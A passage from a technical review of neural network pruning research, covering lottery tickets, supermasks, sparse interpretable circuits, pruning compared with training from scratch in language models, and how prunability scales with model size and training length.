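Another circuit uses a heuristic to decide whether a list is inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar rule.

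Gao and colleagues also removed each task's circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task fell severely, so the remaining parts did not contain an adequate backup. This is evidence against spare copies of the circuit or independent rivals to it for these tasks, at least in sparse models. Dense models have room for more redundancy. Training a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an equally capable dense one. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale the method beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

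Later work partly supports the claim that sparse models are easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, unlike the weights of a small dense Pythia model. But an independent replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results of Gao and colleagues and found evidence that the pruned circuits do not match what the sparse models compute.

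## Whether the small network was already there or was made by pruning

A pruned network that works well may never have been a distinct part of the original network. Choosing which weights to delete can achieve much of what training does, and so can retraining the remaining weights. If either step created the small network, its existence is weak evidence about how the original computed.

### Untrained networks that work after deletion

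Zhou and colleagues tested how well a network can perform when its weights are selected but not trained. They trained small image classifiers and found which weights ended up largest. They then returned each network to its initial weights and applied a mask that kept only those weights and set the rest to zero. An untrained digit classifier gets about 10% of its answers right, by chance. With the mask, it got nearly 40%. When the mask kept only weights that ended up large and had the same sign as before training, it got about 80%. They call masks like these supermasks.

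"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" explains this as "masking is training". Suppose one weight starts at 0.30 and ends at 0.02, while another starts at 0.05 and ends at 0.40. Magnitude pruning sets the first weight to zero, very close to its trained value. The second survives and is reset to 0.05, so the mask reproduces the effect of training only on the first.

Zhou and colleagues checked this by changing what happens to the deleted weights. In the usual search for winning tickets, these weights stay at zero while the remaining weights train. Freezing them at their starting values instead generally made the networks significantly worse. But the networks did as well as ordinary tickets or better when only the deleted weights that had moved towards zero during training were set to zero, and the rest were frozen at their starting values. Zeroing only those that had moved away from zero did worse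 than freezing all the deleted weights at their starting values.

One can also train the mask directly. Zhou and colleagues gave each random weight a probability of being kept and used gradient descent to adjust the probabilities but not the weights. After they scaled up the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones, the masked network reached 97.8% accuracy on digits, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, their deepest network reached 76.3%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary training.

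Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. Their method gives each weight a score and keeps a fixed percentage of the weights in each layer, those with the highest scores. For a weight w from unit u to unit v, gradient descent updates the score s by

s ← s − α·g·z·w

where α is the learning rate, z is the output of u, and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the input of v. Ordinary training would change the weight itself by −α·g·z. The score therefore rises when training would have pushed the weight further from zero, and falls when training would have pulled it towards zero. The method selects weights instead of changing them, but it follows the same signal.

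"What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?" reports that a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights contained a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and just as accurate. The subnetwork's weights were never trained, but the mask that selected them was trained for 100 passes through the labelled images.

### Why random weights are enough

Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that any large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs as well as a trained network. In 2020, Malach and colleagues proved a version of this, often called the strong lottery ticket theorem. For any target network of a given size, a large enough random network will almost certainly contain a subnetwork that closely approximates the target without any training.

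A later proof by Pensia and colleagues shows why the random network need not be enormous. Suppose the target multiplies a positive input x by 0.60. The random network has an extra layer, whose units provide six routes from x to the output. Each route multiplies x by a random number:

0.71, −0.45, 0.38, −0.12, 0.93, −0.64

With all six routes in place, the output is 0.81x. Keeping only the routes with 0.71 and −0.12 gives 0.59x, which is close to the target. Keeping only the routes with −0.45, 0.38 and −0.12 gives −0.19x, which approximates a weight of −0.20. Finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total is called the subset-sum problem.

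Six numbers have 64 subsets. Here their totals run from −1.21 to 2.02, with an average gap of about 0.05. Each further route doubles the number of subsets and so roughly halves the gaps. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes only three or four more routes. (Negative inputs need their own routes, because the usual type of unit outputs zero when its sum is negative.)

The construction repeats this for every weight in the target. A larger target has more small errors that add up, so each weight has to be approximated more accurately, but that takes few extra routes. If the target has width d and depth l, the random network has to be twice as deep and wider by a factor of about log(d·l). Malach and colleagues had looked for a single random weight close to each target weight, which required a factor of about d⁴l². For a target with 10 layers of 100 units, ignoring constants, their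 factor is 10 billion and the log(d·l) factor is about 7.

The target can be any network of the right size, so the same random network contains a good digit classifier and also one that gets every digit wrong. "Containing" a solution in this sense shows only that the random network is large, because everything specific to the task is in the mask.

The choice of mask can carry a lot of information. There are 2ⁿ possible masks over n weights, so choosing one can convey up to n bits. At 50% sparsity, that is almost one bit per weight, about half of what Allen-Zhu and Li found trained language models could store per weight. Even specifying which 3.6% of LeNet's 266,000 weights to keep, as Frankle and Carbin did for one of their winning tickets, takes about 60,000 bits.

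### Pruning as optimization

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, objected on similar grounds to Frankle and Carbin's conjecture that training finds and strengthens a subnetwork with lucky starting weights. An untrained network may contain a subnetwork that can recognize dogs, but only after everything else has been deleted. In the intact network, the same units also receive signals through the other weights and do something different. On this view, pruning is a powerful form of optimization that changes what the remaining units do, rather than exposing a dog detector that was already there.

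The six routes illustrate Wentworth's objection. The intact network outputs 0.81x, and no unit in it computes 0.59x, so training has no such output to strengthen. The objection does not apply to the lottery ticket hypothesis itself, which is only that a subnetwork can learn by itself.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, observed this effect in networks simple enough to interpret. The networks were trained on several groups of four on-off inputs to report whether all four inputs were on in any group. Each network first mixes all the inputs, but one can undo the mixing mathematically and see how each hidden unit responds to each input. After training, many units show clear patterns, such as a positive response to all four inputs in a group. Because every response is a sum over all of a unit's weights, deleting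 some of them changes the whole pattern.

In the run Bebchuk and Shavit describe in detail, the trained dense network was 97.8% accurate. Keeping only the largest quarter of its first-layer weights cut its accuracy to 72.5%. But applying the same mask to the untrained weights gave 85.6%, and training from there gave 96.3%. Deletion alone had created many of the useful patterns. They conclude that a ticket is not a finished circuit already present in the starting weights.

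However, the mask contained information about the dense network. In another experiment, they deleted half of the first-layer weights, reset the rest and trained them. The sparse network rebuilt 53% of the dense network's patterns in the same units when the mask came from the trained dense network, but only 20% when the mask was random. A winning ticket can therefore reveal something about the solution the dense network reached, even if there was no working subnetwork at the start.

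The same objection applies to trained networks. Wen and colleagues found in 2023 that pruning can produce subnetworks unlike the original, so a correct explanation of the pruned network may be wrong about the full one.

Even a simple deletion rule changes a language model's internal features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) studies this in three Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. It uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into many separate features. In one Gemma model, deleting the smallest 30% of weights (magnitude pruning) preserved 76% of the features in the least often active fifth, but only 15% of those in the most often active fifth. Wanda, another pruning method, preserved features up to 3.7 times better than magnitude pruning.

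This seems to contradict the prediction that pruning destroys rare features first. But the evidence is weak, because autoencoders trained with different random seeds learned very few of the same features. The features that survived also had no more effect on the model's output than the ones that didn't.

### Retraining compared with starting from scratch

Retraining after pruning can itself build the small network. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2019), Liu, Sun and colleagues compared pruned and retrained image classifiers with networks of the same shape trained from random weights. After structured pruning, the networks trained from scratch did as well as the pruned ones or better. This suggests that structured pruning is useful for the shape it finds rather than the weights it keeps. When individual weights were pruned instead, the networks trained from scratch did worse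 than the pruned ones in larger-scale tests.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with language models in *Small LLMs*. They trained a network with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens of web text, removed half of it with each of six pruning methods, and retrained each pruned network on another 50 billion tokens. For each pruned network, they also trained two controls of the same shape from new random weights, one on only the 50 billion retraining tokens and the other on all 250 billion. Where pruning had deleted individual weights, the controls used a fixed mask.

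The table gives average accuracy on eight tests. The dense network scored 68.6% after training on 200 billion tokens, and guessing would give about 34%. The "2:4" versions keep two of every four weights, a pattern that some chips can process faster.

| Pruning method | Parts deleted | Right after pruning | After retraining | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
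| Minitron-depth | Layers | 41.5% | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Minitron-width | Channels | 33.5% | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | Channels and heads | 48.6% | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | Parts of several kinds | 63.3% | 65.9% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | Single weights | 56.0% | 66.7% | 61.5% | 66.2% |
| Wanda | Single weights | 64.3% | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | Single weights | 60.9% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 67.1% |
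| SparseGPT | Single weights | 65.4% | 67.5% | 61.9% | 66.3% |

When trained on the same 50 billion tokens, every pruned network beat its control by 3.7 to 8.8 percentage points, so the surviving weights were a better starting point than random ones.

The results were mixed when the pruned networks were compared with networks trained from scratch for longer. The network pruned by removing layers scored 64.4%, while a fresh network of the same shape scored 66.2%. The network pruned by removing single weights with Wanda scored 68.1%, compared with 67.2% for its fresh counterpart. Xu and colleagues conclude that fine-grained pruning preserves knowledge that extra training text can't fully replace, whereas coarse pruning mostly provides a better starting point for training.

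That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA delete whole components, yet they also beat the longer runs, while the 2:4 version of SparseGPT did not. Wanda's lead is only 0.9 points, and each average is uncertain by about 0.4 points, judging by the error margins Xu and colleagues give for the separate tests. They did not measure how much results vary between training runs.

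The controls for single-weight pruning were also at a disadvantage, because sparse networks with a fixed mask and new random weights are hard to train, as Frankle and Carbin had found. Xu and colleagues themselves suggest that this may partly explain why the inherited weights did better. The total number of tokens was equal, but the pruned networks took more computation to produce, because their parent trained at full size for the first 200 billion tokens.

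The scores right after pruning are better evidence about the original network. Wanda's subnetwork scored 64.3% before any retraining, so it kept almost seven eighths of the dense network's lead over guessing. Its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 9.0 to 15.0, an added loss of about 0.5 nats per token, so it had still lost a good deal. (The high score for Sheared LLaMA is less informative, because that method trains the weights while it searches for the mask.)

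The network with channels removed, by contrast, scored no better than guessing right after pruning, with a perplexity of nearly 37,000. After retraining it reached 66.3%, compared with 59.9% for a fresh network given the same 50 billion tokens. Its weights evidently still held something useful, even though they no longer worked together. An advantage over a fresh network after retraining therefore doesn't show that the subnetwork could already do the task.

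When more layers were removed, the advantage over equal retraining shrank from 3.7 points at 50% to 1.2 at 62.5% and 0.7 at 75%. It disappeared at 81%, where only two of the 32 layers were left. When Xu and colleagues removed channels instead, the advantage was still 5.1 points at 81%. With half the layers removed, the advantage over an equally long run from scratch also shrank as retraining went on, from 10.9 points after 10 billion tokens to 0.8 after 500 billion.

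### Sparse networks that were never subnetworks

The best small version of a network may be a new set of sparse weights rather than a subnetwork of the original. *The feature-space alignment hypothesis for neural network sparsity* (Kong, Adler and Shavit, 2026) studies pruning in a controlled setting where the features that the weights compute are visible. Under standard pruning, accuracy collapsed when these features diverged from those of the dense network. The researchers then optimized new sparse weights, independently of the original ones, to preserve the dense network's features. With the same amount of retraining, the resulting networks recovered performance on logic and vision tasks at sparsities where standard pruning failed.

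The small networks still depended on the original, because the search was designed to copy its features, but they did not have to be present among its weights. The result also weakens the inference that a function needs more weights whenever standard pruning fails at some sparsity. The function may still fit into that many weights, just not into a selection of the original ones.

### Which results are evidence about the original

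How much a pruned network reveals about the original depends on whether its solution was already in the original or was made by pruning. Neither magnitude pruning nor Wanda uses the correct outputs, so these methods are unlikely to create a new solution. If the network still works without retraining, the surviving weights were probably already computing most of the function. The one-shot results for language models at 50% sparsity are good evidence of this. SparseGPT's results are slightly less direct evidence because SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights. They show that half the weights can compute most of the function, but not that those weights did so before pruning.

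A mask found by gradient descent needs more checks, since the search may have created the behaviour. Researchers can run the same search on an untrained network, as in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, and see whether the resulting subnetwork performs equally well. They can also remove the subnetwork from the intact model and see whether the behaviour disappears. Bhaskar and colleagues did this for the core heads in BERT, and Chang and Bergen did it for the weights that predict the next token from the current one. A mask over BERT's 144 heads can encode at most 144 bits, so it can encode much less of a solution than a mask over millions of single weights.

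Once a pruned network has been retrained, the useful evidence of what it inherited from the original is its advantage over a network trained from scratch on the same text. Even the extreme pruning of LLaMA-2-7B by Jang and colleagues left a network that had inherited a lot. At 95% sparsity, it reached a perplexity of 13.48 after training on 524 million tokens. The controls that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch had over ten times as many non-zero weights, but their perplexities on the same test were about 19 after 10 billion tokens. The comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently. But much of what the pruned network inherited may have been useful only as a starting point for retraining, as it was in the network that scored no better than chance immediately after pruning.

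## How prunability changes with model size and training length

Three explanations of prunability predict that if a small and a large network are trained on the same text, a larger share of the large network's weights should be removable. If removable weights are spare capacity, the large network should have a larger share to spare. If they were useful only for learning, the large network began with more of them. If networks hold overlapping heuristics, the large one has room for more, so its remaining parts should make up for more of any damage. But if training puts every parameter to use, the removable share shouldn't grow with size, and any apparent growth should come from tests that miss the losses pruning causes.

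The views also differ on how longer training should affect prunability. If prunable weights are spare capacity, there should be fewer of them as long as the network keeps learning, and very little should be left to remove if training eventually fills every parameter. If they are leftovers of training, their number should hardly change after the early steps, once the network has settled into the region of its final solution. If prunability comes from overlapping heuristics, it could rise or fall. BERT came to use more heads as it began to generalize, while the parity networks stopped using most of their units.

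### Larger OPT models lose less

Frantar and Alistarh used SparseGPT to prune every model in the OPT family to 50% sparsity without retraining. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 and the loss that SparseGPT added.

| OPT model | Dense | SparseGPT, 50% | Added loss (nats per token) | Magnitude pruning, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.66 | 36.85 | 0.29 | 193 |
| 350M | 22.00 | 31.58 | 0.36 | 98 |
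| 1.3B | 14.62 | 17.46 | 0.18 | 17,000 |
| 2.7B | 12.47 | 13.48 | 0.08 | 265 |
| 6.7B | 10.86 | 11.55 | 0.06 | 969 |
| 13B | 10.13 | 11.17 | 0.10 | 12,000 |
| 30B | 9.56 | 9.79 | 0.02 | 168 |
| 66B | 9.34 | 9.32 | 0.00 | 4,200 |
| 175B | 8.35 | 8.21 | −0.02 | 43,000 |

Larger models generally lost less performance when pruned, and the largest improved slightly, although Frantar and Alistarh think the improvement is specific to the test set. They speculated that larger models lose less because they are overparameterized, but left the question to future work.

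Magnitude pruning gives roughly the opposite trend, with larger models tending to deteriorate more. The added loss at a given sparsity therefore depends both on how many weights a model can spare and on how well the pruning method finds them.

The benefit of pruning these models does not grow with size if each pruned model is compared with a dense model about half its size, which has a similar number of non-zero weights. The pruned 2.7B model beats the dense 1.3B model by 0.08 nats. The pruned 30B and 66B models beat the dense 13B and 30B models by only about 0.03 nats each, and the pruned 13B model is 0.03 nats worse than the dense 6.7B model.

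Frantar and Alistarh soon doubted that the trend was about spare weights. In *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) suggested that larger trained models are simply more robust to small disturbances of any kind. They also questioned whether SparseGPT's results would carry over to newer models that are "much less undertrained". If training stopped long before the largest OPT models used their capacity, short training would partly explain their prunability.

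### A law for pruned image classifiers

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's error or loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Researchers use the results of many training runs to choose the formula's form and fit its constants. Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020) found a scaling law for iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding in *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*. They varied the depth, width and training data of residual networks on CIFAR-10 and pruned them step by step, producing 4,301 networks to compare.

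Every network followed the same course. The error stayed roughly flat at first, then rose as a power of the density d (the fraction of weights left), and finally levelled off at a high value. For a network with error ε₀ before pruning and ε₁ on the final plateau, the formula is

ε = ε₀ · [(d² + q²) / (d² + p²)]^(γ/2), where q = p · (ε₁/ε₀)^(1/γ)

The error starts to rise near density q and levels off again at roughly density p. The constant γ sets how steeply it rises. For example, if ε₀ is 9%, ε₁ is 90%, γ is 1 and p is 0.005, then q is 0.05, and the error is 9.3% at 80% sparsity, 12.7% at 95% and 41% at 99%.

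When fitted to each network separately, the formula gave predictions that differed from the measured error by less than 2% of that error on average, with a standard deviation below 4%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then found that depth l, width w and density can substitute for one another. Once pruning has gone past the first plateau, networks of quite different shapes have the same error if they have the same value of

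m = l^φ · w^ψ · d

where φ and ψ are constants for the family of networks. The number of weights in such a network grows with the square of its width. If ψ were 2, doubling the width would allow a quarter of the density at the same error, so the number of weights needed would not change. That is what the spare-capacity view predicts. If ψ were smaller, the wider network would have to keep more weights.

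Real networks don't fit the simple prediction at every size. In *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) looked for the smallest pruned network that reaches a given error. The best starting point was a network somewhat more accurate than required, pruned until its error rose to the target. Starting with an even larger network left more weights at the same error. So this method, at least, can't remove all the surplus weights from a very large network. Matveev and colleagues found much the same in their small student networks.

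### Sparsity as a multiplier on size

CIFAR-10 is small enough that networks soon stop improving, which makes it easy for them to have weights to spare. Frantar and colleagues therefore studied transformers on datasets so large that longer training kept helping. They trained T5 language models on up to 65 billion tokens and image models on up to 1.8 billion pictures, deleting the smallest weights gradually during the middle half of training. Across 160 runs, with final sparsities of 0 to 87.5%, the loss followed

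L = (a·(1 − S)^b + c) / N^β + (A/D)^α + E

where S is the sparsity, N is the number of non-zero weights left, D is the amount of training data and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Sparsity appears only in the term for size, and it multiplies that term by the same factor for every N.

To see how much a sparse network gains from the weights it had earlier, one can look for the dense network with the same loss. If the dense network has kN weights, then

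k = [(a + c) / (a·(1 − S)^b + c)]^(1/β)

A pruned model that keeps N weights performs as well as a dense model with k × N weights, where k depends on the sparsity but not on the model's size. At 75% sparsity, k is 2.16 for language models and 2.17 for image models. A language model that starts with 400 million weights and keeps 100 million therefore performs as well as a dense model with 216 million, which is just over half its original size.

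This formula does not make larger models proportionally easier to prune. Frantar and colleagues fitted it to language models with at most 85 million non-zero weights, but its prediction was also close for a model that started with 2.3 billion weights and lost 75% of them. They note that earlier experiments with Gopher, a DeepMind language model, also found that the benefit was similar at each model size, reaching at most a factor of about 2.5, at 90% sparsity.

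The formula can explain part of the OPT trend even if large models have no extra spare capacity. Suppose pruning raises the size term by 10% in every model. If that term is 0.5 nats in a small model and 0.1 nats in a large one, pruning adds 0.05 nats to the small model's loss and 0.01 to the large one's. The large model seems easier to prune, although both have lost the same fraction of their effective size.

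### The average number of weights during training

Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, proposed an even simpler rule for language models pruned during pretraining. The standard formula for a dense model's final loss also works for these models if you replace the model's size with its average number of weights over the run. They tested this on models that started with 58 to 468 million parameters and ended with up to 80% sparsity. The predicted loss differed from the actual loss by 0.016 on average.

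In the best general schedule that Jin and colleagues found, the model trains at full size for the first quarter of the computation, loses weights over the next half, and trains at its final sparsity for the last quarter. A model that ends with 20% of its weights averages about 40% over training. It therefore matches a dense model twice its final size, which they call a "2x lossless compression rate". "Lossless" is relative to that dense model. The sparse model is still worse than the original would have been if it had kept all its weights and trained on the same text.

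This is more consistent with extra weights helping during training than with their having always been idle. Under this rule, a weight that is removed halfway through training counts half as much as one that stays, and its contribution to learning lasts after it is removed.

However, the rule doesn't agree well with the earlier results at every sparsity. The table compares the average number of weights over Frantar and colleagues' schedule with the dense size they found equivalent. N is again the number of weights left at the end.

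| Final sparsity | Weights at the start | Average during training | Equivalent dense language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2N | 1.38N | 1.59N |
| 75% | 4N | 2.13N | 2.16N |
| 87.5% | 8N | 3.63N | 2.63N |

The two agree almost exactly at 75%, but at 87.5% the average predicts much too good a result. Jin and colleagues tested only up to 80%, and the two groups used different models and training settings. Still, this mismatch suggests that the rule fails when too few weights are left to hold what the larger network learned.

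### Retrained models of different sizes

Jang and colleagues gradually pruned much larger language models after pretraining. The table below shows the ratio of pruned to dense perplexity on WikiText-2. The last column is approximate and uses the models' nominal sizes.

| Model | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity | Retraining tokens per surviving weight, at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2.12 | 2.46 | 3.60 | 1.5 |
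| LLaMA-2-13B | 2.06 | 2.61 | 4.52 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.97 | 2.54 | 4.27 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.91 | 2.26 | 3.32 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.95 | 2.32 | 3.38 | 1.3 |

At 70% sparsity, larger models still have a slight advantage. The ratio is 1.37 for LLaMA-2-7B, 1.36 for the 13B version and 1.31 for Qwen2.5-32B. By 95% sparsity the advantage is gone, and both LLaMA-2 models have a ratio of about 2.28 on C4, a test set of web text.

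The comparison isn't quite fair to the larger models. In the main experiments, every model was retrained on the same 524 million tokens, so the larger ones had less text for each weight they kept. At 95% and 99% sparsity, Jang and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2-13B with a fifth of the learning rate they used for the 7B model, although their tests on a small OPT model showed that high sparsity requires a higher learning rate. The 13B model might have performed better with more retraining or better settings.

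Starting with a larger model also didn't help when about the same number of weights remained after pruning. LLaMA-2-13B at 95% sparsity keeps about 650 million weights and has a perplexity of 12.72, while LLaMA-2-7B at 90% keeps about 700 million and has a perplexity of 11.60. Qwen3-8B at 95% and Qwen3-4B at 90% both keep about 400 million, and the smaller model again has the lower perplexity, 14.90 compared with 16.08. This resembles Rosenfeld's finding that one can start with too large a network, though the fixed retraining budget could explain the result here.

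Pruned models performed only slightly better than much smaller dense ones. OPT-1.3B with 90.5% of its weights removed had a perplexity of 25.23, compared with 27.60 for the dense 125-million-parameter version. Qwen2.5-1.5B at 67% sparsity had a perplexity of 12.03, compared with 12.87 for the dense 0.5-billion-parameter version. If nine tenths of the weights in OPT-1.3B had been unused, removing them should have left its perplexity close to the full model's 14.62.

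### Whether larger models repair more damage

The heuristics view predicts that larger models should compensate better when they lose a part. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested this on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The models did the name-copying task from earlier research on self-repair. The score was the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. (A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities.)

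The attention heads that copy the right name raise this score, and copy-suppression heads push it back down. When Gupta and colleagues removed copying heads, they broke the effect into parts:

harm = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the removed heads. R is the reduction in suppression by the suppression heads, which now have less to suppress. B is the net change in the contributions of all the other heads and ordinary units, and N is the effect of the final rescaling. If nothing else in the network responds, the harm equals D.

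The same number of heads can matter much more in one model than in another, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the same D instead. When D was 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model compensated for all of it and ended about 0.05 logits above its normal score, while the 12-billion-parameter model still had a harm of 0.38 logits.

They repeated the comparison on 2,000 new prompts with a D of about 0.8. All values are in logits.

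| Model | Lost contribution (D) | Less suppression (R) | Other parts (B) | Rescaling (N) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models recovered fully, but for different reasons. In the smallest, most of the repair came from reduced suppression, which doesn't require a second route for copying the name. This model normally suppresses the right name by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model, so it has far more suppression to reduce. In the 1B and 1.4B models, other parts produced nearly all of the repair.

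The larger models do have backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues stopped selected heads in the 12B model from responding to the damage, the harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88. Most of the positive response in that model was spread across 34 heads, compared with one in the 1B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that with so many heads responding, some responses may cancel others, but haven't tested this.

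These results are evidence against the prediction that models with more parameters repair damage better, but they don't show that pruning does more harm to larger models overall. The experiment held the damage constant, whereas pruning half of a large model's weights may do less initial damage. When Gupta and colleagues removed half of all attention heads at random, they found no consistent trend with size, but repair declined with size when they chose masks that removed many of the most important copying heads.

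Similar experiments on OPT models supported the trend. After the copying heads' weights were rounded to 4 bits, 41% of the heads' lost contribution remained as harm in the smallest OPT model and 98% in one with 6.7 billion parameters, so the larger model repaired less of the damage. But all the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, which gave the smallest about 29 times as much text per parameter as the largest. This could partly explain the difference in repair. The evidence also covers only one simple task, with sentences built from templates.

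### The share of layers that do new work

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) studied the effect of model size, mostly without deleting anything. They compared what each layer of a Qwen-2.5 model adds with the running total of all layers' outputs. In much of the first half of the network, layers tend to cancel part of that total, while later layers mostly strengthen it. They treat the point where this changes as the model's effective depth.

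In the base model with 1.5 billion parameters, the change came after 17 of 28 layers, or 61%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it came after 44 to 47 of 64 layers, or 69–73%, depending on the task. The values in between did not rise steadily, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the share of layers before the change is roughly stable. Harder maths problems did not consistently increase it. This suggests that the extra layers in larger models are not mainly idle, since idle layers should have lowered the share.

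Two other measures were based on where a layer's provisional prediction begins to resemble the final one. These gave higher shares, mostly between 75% and 97%, which rose slightly in larger models. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable, and one model's effective depth came out at only 7% on one task. A layer that strengthens existing signals may also still be needed, since deleting single layers damaged performance in maths and programming.

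### Training for longer

In the formula of Frantar and colleagues, the data term doesn't depend on sparsity, so a 75%-sparse language model is equivalent to a dense one 2.16 times its size however long both have trained. Their runs covered a fourfold range of training lengths for language models and an eightfold range for image models. Jin and colleagues trained models of each size on two amounts of text, one more than 10 times and the other more than 20 times the amount that would give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The same rule about average size fitted both.

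Frantar and colleagues also report that the "optimal sparsity" rises with longer training. They fixed the final number of weights and the training computation, and asked whether it was better to start with a larger network. At 50% sparsity, starting with twice as many weights raises the computation per token by about 38%, even if the hardware can skip every deleted weight, so the sparse model sees only 73% as much text. The missing text outweighs the benefit of the additional starting weights in a short run, but not in a long one, where extra text helps less. The rise in optimal sparsity therefore doesn't mean that a network accumulates removable weights as it trains.

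Both studies deleted weights during training, so they can't show how a finished model's prunability depends on its training. Frantar and colleagues came closer to testing this in one experiment, where they trained image models on 16 billion pictures and then pruned them during an additional run 5.6% as long. According to their scaling law, models pruned throughout training could have reached the same quality with about a quarter of the total data at 50% or 75% sparsity, and about a seventh at 87.5%. The short pruning run apparently removed much of the benefit of the long dense training. This is consistent with late training storing useful details in many weights, but a longer recovery phase might have preserved more of them.

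The law for image classifiers gives a clearer reason to expect that better-trained networks can lose a smaller share of their weights before their error rises. Rosenfeld found that the constants p, γ and ε₁ stayed roughly the same when the number of training images changed. In the earlier example, suppose more images lower the unpruned error from 9% to 4.5%. The density at which the error starts to rise, q, then doubles from 0.05 to 0.1. At 95% sparsity, the better-trained network's error more than doubles, from 4.5% to 10%, while the error of the network trained on fewer images rises only from 9% to 12.7%. At 99%, both errors are about 40%, so the benefit of the additional images has almost disappeared.

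Less direct evidence supports the same conclusion. Later in training, Pythia models needed more precise weights, and Manning-Coe and colleagues' tiny modular addition networks became harder to prune.

A more direct test would prune saved checkpoints of one language model to the same sparsities with the same one-shot method. Repeating this for models of several sizes, compared both at equal training text per parameter and at equal total training text, would separate the effect of size from that of training length. Average loss alone would be a poor measure, because late training may mostly add rare facts. The test should also measure whether pruning makes later checkpoints lose more of the facts that appeared only a few times in the training text.
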